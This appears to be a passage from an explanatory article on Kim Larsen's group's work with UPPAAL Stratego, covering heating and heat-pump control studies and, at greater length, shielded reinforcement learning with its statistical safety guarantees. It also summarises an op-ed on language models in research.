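The first heating study concerned a family house with 11 rooms, each with its own loop of hot water under the floor. Every 15 minutes, the existing "bang-bang" controller opens the valve for each room that is below its target temperature and closes the others. It ignores the weather forecast and the heat that passes between rooms. Stratego takes both into account, along with the likelihood that a door is open. Eleven valves allow 2,048 combinations every 15 minutes, far too many to plan days ahead, so Stratego learns a strategy for the near future only and recalculates it every period.

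In their 2018 slides, *Optimal Controller Synthesis with Application to Floor Heating*, Lux and Srba compare the two controllers over three days in the weather of five cities. The comfort penalty, which measures how far rooms stray from their targets, was 36 to 52 percent lower with the better controller. It fell from 14,583 to 8,342 in Aalborg's weather. In the weather of Anadyr, in the Russian Far East, it fell from about 2.4 million to 1.5 million, so even the better controller left the rooms far from their targets. The tests ran at 60 times normal speed on a demonstrator with the same hardware as the house.

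Larsen and his colleagues later turned to heat pumps, aiming to buy electricity when it is cheap and store the heat. *End to end heat pump control* tested this on a simulated family house. In *Towards Model-Driven Heat Pump Control in a Multi-Story Building*, Hasrat, Andersen and colleagues then studied six occupied apartments in northern Denmark that share a heat pump and a 200-litre water tank. They fitted a thermal model to a year of sensor readings and compared Stratego with the building's existing control, which sets the heat according to the weather.

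| Study | Baseline | Result with Stratego | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux and Srba | Bang-bang control | Comfort penalty 36–52% lower, energy use 2–12% lower | Accelerated simulation on real hardware |
| *End to end heat pump control* | Bang-bang control | Heating cost up to 33% lower, similar comfort | Simulated house |
| Hasrat and colleagues | Weather-compensated control | Energy cost 43% lower, comfort maintained | Model of a real building |

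The 43 percent is an estimate of what the residents could save, based on data already recorded in the building. Hasrat and colleagues also recommended re-estimating the model regularly, because a building's thermal behaviour changes over time and earlier studies had found that a model fitted in one season performs poorly in another. A guarantee based on such a model would also go out of date.

The baselines matter too, because a bang-bang controller does not plan at all and is easy to beat. In the field test of home heating and cooling, a good model-based planner matched or surpassed reinforcement learning. Larsen sometimes described results more generously than they warranted. In the abstract of an earlier TU Graz lecture, *Learning, Synthesis and Verification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, he listed "energy-optimal floor-heating systems" among his examples. But *End-to-End Heat-Pump Control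 Using UPPAAL Stratego*, from his own group, describes the floor-heating work as "focusing purely on maximizing comfort", so the energy savings of 2 to 12 percent were a by-product.

These heating figures measure comfort, energy and cost. They show that Stratego's learning component can improve on simple controllers, but they don't test the safety claim, because the case for absolute guarantees rests on systems that can kill, and home heating isn't one of them.

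Storm-water ponds, which hold back rain and release it gradually, are a closer match. *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds* (2021) used the full method, computing a safe strategy before any learning began. The learner trained on simulated runs from a model of the ponds. Larsen and his co-authors published a journal article on the subject in 2024, *Optimal control strategies for stormwater detention ponds*, which Aalborg University lists among his work.

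From 2021 to 2024, the pump manufacturer Grundfos and the utilities HOFOR and Aarhus Vand were partners in Aalborg University's project *Verifiable and safe AI for Autonomous Systems*, for which Larsen was a contact. The project aimed to develop easy-to-use verification tools for safety-critical systems, including water management. The partnership shows demand for the method, but it is not evidence that a utility used Stratego to control a pond.

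There is less evidence on traffic signals. Larsen listed "safe and optimal traffic controllers" among the industrial examples in the earlier Graz lecture, and in 2022 he included traffic control among the successful applications. Neither abstract gives a baseline, a result, or any indication of whether the controllers ran real signals.

### Language models

Larsen has also commented on language models, which his tools do not control. With Ditlevsen and two other co-authors from the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters, he wrote *ChatGPT ushers research into a new era*, an opinion piece for the Danish political news site Altinget. They expected the models to save researchers time by summarising literature and handling routine tasks, and eventually to help them find new ideas. They were writing at the time of GPT-4, which they placed at the level of an accomplished first-year university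 student, a level language models have since far surpassed.

Their worries resemble the ones in his talks on control. A language model produces probable answers that "are not necessarily true", they wrote, and its errors can be convincing and hard to detect. Companies keep their algorithms secret, so outsiders can't know what information an answer is based on. The authors called for a code of conduct requiring researchers to disclose how they use language models, so that others can assess and reproduce the results. They also wanted transparency about training data.

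They doubted that pausing the technology, as had been proposed, was "even possible". They thought it would be better for researchers to embrace language models and help decide how to use them.

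## AISoLA and after, 2023 to 2026: shields where exact proof is out of reach

UPPAAL Tiga can prove a strategy safe because timed games are simple enough to solve exactly, but many physical systems are not. When a system mixes switches with nonlinear differential equations, no algorithm can always decide which states it can reach, so an exact shield may be impossible to compute. Brorholt, Larsen and three co-authors presented a practical substitute at AISoLA in 2023, where Larsen co-organised the track "Verification meets Learning and Statistics". *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* replaces the hardest part of the proof with systematic simulation.

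### Sampling instead of proof

Their running example is a ball that a player has to keep bouncing. Each bounce costs the ball between 3 and 15 percent of its speed. Every tenth of a second the player decides whether to hit it, and a hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. The method computes a shield in five steps:

1. Cut the possible heights and velocities into a grid of small rectangular cells.
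2. Pick evenly spaced points in each cell. Four per dimension makes 16.
3. From each point, simulate each action for a tenth of a second and record the cell where the ball ends up.
4. Treat the result as a game in which the player picks an action and an opponent picks any of the recorded cells.
5. Discard the cells where the ball is dead, then every cell where each action could lead to a discarded cell, and repeat until nothing changes. The shield allows an action only if none of its recorded cells has gone.

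The shield would be provably safe for the model if step 3 found every cell the ball could reach, but simulation can miss some. Suppose a cell covers heights from 0.50 to 0.60 metres and the ball is falling at 5 metres per second. From 0.60 metres, the ball ends the step 5 centimetres above the ground, still falling, and from 0.50 it bounces and ends at about 4 centimetres, rising. From 0.55 it ends almost exactly at ground level, which two samples at the ends of the cell would not reveal. The game leaves out any missed outcome, so if that outcome is unsafe, the shield may allow the action that leads to it.

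In a check of 100 million random states, three points per dimension already captured more than 99 percent of the ball's moves. The remaining fraction matters most for safety, so the researchers tested each shield for a million runs with a player that acted at random, since a trained player might rarely attempt anything dangerous. They found an unsafe run with two points per dimension but none with four.

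This is why they claim statistical safety and write that "hard safety guarantees are out of reach". If a million runs produce no violation, the probability of safety is above about 99.9995 percent, at 99 percent confidence. Brorholt and colleagues report that figure for their other models. For the ball they report 99.9999 percent, which would take about 5 million runs without a violation.

A shield can still be safe when the game misses a transition, because the game is also pessimistic: it lets the opponent choose any outcome recorded for the cell, including outcomes that are impossible from the ball's exact position. The team's tests on a circuit that raises 10 volts to 15 show both effects. On the coarsest grid, using two points per dimension produced a shield that stayed safe in a million runs. With three or four points, the algorithm found more transitions and no safe strategy on that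 grid. The first shield had therefore come from an incomplete game, which the million runs had not revealed. A finer grid solved the problem.

For the ball, there is an exact alternative to sampling. JuliaReach, a tool that computes an outer limit on where a system can go, produced a shield that was safe by construction, but it took 41 hours. Sampling took 19 minutes on the same grid of 3.6 million cells. The ball is an easy case for exact methods because its differential equations are linear.

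### The ball with and without a shield

In 2025 the group built the method into UPPAAL. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues ran the ball example from start to finish in *Uppaal Coshy* (2025). They trained a learner to minimise the number of hits in 120 seconds, with no shield and no penalty for a dead ball. It learned never to hit the ball. Then they computed a shield, which took 218 seconds, and trained a second learner that could choose only actions the shield allowed.

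| Learner | Average hits in 120 seconds | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unshielded | about 0 | 10,000 of 10,000 |
| Shielded | 34.6 | 0 of 10,000 |

The second result means that the chance of losing the ball is below 0.053 percent per run, at 99 percent confidence. The unshielded learner was a weak baseline, though, because its goal did not discourage a dead ball. The 2023 study used a fairer baseline, a learner penalised 1 for each hit and 1,000 for a dead ball. It hit the ball about 48 times in 120 seconds and still was not safe. The two studies model the ball slightly differently, so 48 and 34.6 are not strictly comparable.

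Whether the shield is on during training also matters. In the 2023 version of the cruise control problem, a car that trained under the shield accumulated a distance of 6,912. A car that trained without it, and had the shield correct its unsafe choices only afterwards, accumulated 11,371. The second car had learned a strategy that relied on actions the shield then blocked.

### What can anyone guarantee?

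Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) were more sceptical in the same AISoLA track. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, they argued that existing work on learned components does not achieve provable guarantees. Methods for verifying neural networks can handle only a limited number of neurons or varying inputs. Safety engineers can hope that a conventional program is perfect, but they can't hope this of a learned model because its failures are too easy to find. Often nobody has written down exactly what the model should do.

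They proposed to test and improve a learned component until it stops getting better, then establish a statistical bound on its failures and work out what this implies for the whole system. Their measure weights each failure by how often the input occurs in use. Suppose a network misreads 0.1 percent of clear images and 10 percent of foggy ones. It fails on 0.2 percent of all images if 1 percent are foggy, and on 2.1 percent if 20 percent are foggy. So a statistical guarantee also depends on a model, in this case of the conditions in which the network will be used.

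A shield avoids part of this problem because it checks each proposed action against a table, so nobody has to analyse the network that proposed it, however large. The objection still applies to any network that supplies the shield with the position of the car or the ball. For hybrid systems, the two papers' positions are similar, since Larsen's group also offers a statistical bound rather than the absolute guarantees he called for in Graz.

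In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Könighofer, Bloem and other shielding researchers surveyed the limits of shielding. Two of them, Bettina Könighofer and Nils Jansen, had organised the 2023 track with Larsen. They first warn, as Platzer does, that a shield's guarantees "are always relative to the world model". Shields can also require too much computation. The best methods handle models with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. A restrictive shield can keep a learner from exploring enough to find the best strategy.

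Sometimes no absolute shield exists. A delivery drone, for example, can't rule out a collision if other aircraft behave erratically enough. Engineers can then use a probabilistic shield, which allows an action if the risk of a violation within a set number of steps can be kept at or below a limit. The survey uses a small example to show that the total risk can still exceed that limit. In the example, a risky action causes a crash one time in ten, a safe action never does, and the limit is 10 percent over four steps. The shield allows the risky action at every step, because the agent could choose the safe one from then on. An agent that takes the risky action four times crashes with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent.

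In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues in Larsen's group had already answered the main objection, that it is unrealistic to assume a model. They argued that engineers typically derive one from first principles and can represent what they don't know as probabilities. This is convincing for a ball or an electrical circuit, but less so for rain or other drivers, whose behaviour engineers have to estimate from data.

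### Larger systems and smaller shields

The amount of computation required was a more immediate obstacle. A grid with 100 divisions per variable has 10,000 cells for two variables and 100 million for four. At AISoLA, *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) proposed describing the system with different variables, so that a coarse grid would be enough.

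For the ball, they replaced height with mechanical energy:

energy = 9.81 × height + ½ × velocity²

The ball must reach a height of 4 metres to be hit, so if its energy is below 9.81 × 4 = 39.2, the player can never hit it again. This limit is a straight line on a grid of energies and velocities, but on a grid of heights and velocities it is a curve that only very small rectangles can follow closely. When the team repeated this in Coshy, they needed only 1,300 cells and 5 seconds, instead of 1.43 million cells and 218 seconds.

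The authors believe that such transformations are "strictly necessary" for many practical systems, but someone has to find them. In two of the three case studies, they relied on their knowledge of the system. In the third, they built a transformation in two steps, a procedure they hoped to turn into a general method.

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, dealt with the same growth by giving each controller its own shield. They studied a line of ten cars in which the front car drives freely and nine controllers must keep every gap between 0 and 200 metres. A single shield for the whole line would have to track every speed and gap. Even for three cars, the team stopped computing such a shield after 12 hours, with less than 3 percent done.

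Separate shields need some coordination, because a driver can't prevent a collision from behind. The researchers therefore compute each car's shield on the assumption that the car behind will keep its distance. The last car has nobody behind it, so its shield needs no such assumption. That shield justifies the assumption used for the car in front, and so on up the line, so the argument is not circular. When the researchers reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, a joint shield for three cars took 78 minutes to compute, compared with 3 seconds for separate shields.

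This guarantee is absolute for a model with a finite number of speeds and distances, but it reduced performance. The team compared its shielded cars with MAPPO, a leading method for training several learners at once, which received a penalty of 1,600 for every step in an unsafe state. The shielded cars scored 26,435, measured as accumulated distance, where lower is better. The best MAPPO strategy scored 16,854, but the team found that its cars drove very close together and risked a crash. Many other MAPPO strategies scored above 100,000, mainly because of penalties. In a second test, a network of ten chemical production units, the shielded learners did better than MAPPO, scoring 172 against 291.

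In the same year, Larsen gave an invited talk at GandALF on shielded learning. In 2025, when AISoLA celebrated 30 years of UPPAAL, Coshy made the method available to UPPAAL users. It also makes shields smaller by merging neighbouring cells that allow the same actions into larger rectangular regions. This reduced the ball's 1.43 million cells to 2,972 regions, and the energy version to 79. The merged shield allows exactly the same actions as the original, whereas the pruned trees of 2019 excluded some safe actions to save space.

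Automation also weakened the evidence for a shield's safety in some ways. In 2023 the team had covered random effects systematically, for example by simulating the ball's worst possible bounce. Coshy can't detect randomness in a model automatically, so it draws outcomes at random as many times as the user requests and may miss a rare one. Users can also leave variables out of the grid to save time, but the shield may be unsafe if one of those variables matters. Brorholt and colleagues suggested that the tool should also explain why it marks a state as unsafe, which a decision tree doesn't do, to help engineers debug their models.

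### Learning the probabilities

By 2026 the group no longer treated a complete model as the normal case. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that typical applications of reinforcement learning lack such a model. Larsen is a co-author, and the RV 2026 programme page *Kim Guldstrand Larsen* lists him as the paper's speaker at the runtime verification conference.

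The method assumes that the environment does not change and that the engineer knows all its states and which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. For the ten-litre tank, the engineer would know that each step brings 0, 1 or 2 litres of rain, but not how often each amount falls. The method is for systems where some risk is unavoidable, such as an aircraft that occasionally fails to follow an instruction. The tank does not need it, because its table never used the probabilities.

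As the learner acts, the algorithm counts the outcomes and estimates a range for each probability. By default, it computes a new shield from these ranges every 1,000 episodes. Suppose an action has an estimated 10 to 30 percent chance of leading to an unsafe state, and the limit is 20 percent. A cautious shield uses the 30 percent estimate and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses 10 percent and allows it. More data narrows the range, so a cautious shield can allow more actions over time.

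The default way of estimating the ranges gives no statistical guarantee from a finite amount of data. If the learner tries that action 100 times and reaches the unsafe state 15 times, the paper's formula and default settings narrow the range to between 14.5 and 16.4 percent:

(10 × 0.10 + 15) / (10 + 100) = 14.5 percent

(10 × 0.30 + 15) / (10 + 100) = 16.4 percent

The cautious shield now allows the action. But a standard 95 percent confidence interval for 15 out of 100 is about 9 to 23 percent, so the true risk could still exceed the limit. The paper also tests an estimator that produces ranges which, with a chosen confidence (90 percent in the experiments), all contain the true probabilities. This estimator needs more data, and its ranges sometimes stayed too wide to be useful.

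Training is not fully shielded either. In 5 percent of steps the learner picks any action at random, including blocked ones. This is deliberate, because a cautious shield may block a safe action for lack of data, and a learner that tries only allowed actions never collects the data that would unblock it. When the learner explored only allowed actions, it missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

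The shield's limit was a 5 percent risk over the next 100 steps. Like the drone shield in the survey, it ignores risks the learner has already taken, and if no action meets the limit, it allows those closest to the safest. The final strategies were unsafe in at most 4.4 percent of episodes in four environments and in 8.3 percent in the fifth, an aircraft that must avoid another plane. In an environment where the learner collects rewards near a gravity well without crashing into it, shielding made an enormous difference to safety:

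| Learner near the gravity well | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Shield computed from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Shield computed from learned probabilities | 8.27 | 4.0% |

The learned shield was about as safe as the one based on the true probabilities, but the learner earned less than half as much reward with it. Results also depended on the shield's horizon, the number of steps it looked ahead. In one environment, the learner chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the shielded learner took the dangerous road, and 40.1 percent of episodes were unsafe. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road, and no episodes were unsafe.

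In this method, data can correct a wrong probability but cannot add a missing transition. If the engineer lists possible rainfall only up to 2 litres, the algorithm cannot account for a cloudburst of 3, however often one occurs. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) learn the possible transitions as well, at a stated confidence. Their method requires the engineer to supply a minimum probability for any transition that exists. If that minimum is 1 percent, an existing transition has less than a 1 percent chance of not occurring in 459 tries. A cloudburst that comes once in 10,000 steps falls below the minimum, so the method could still leave it out.
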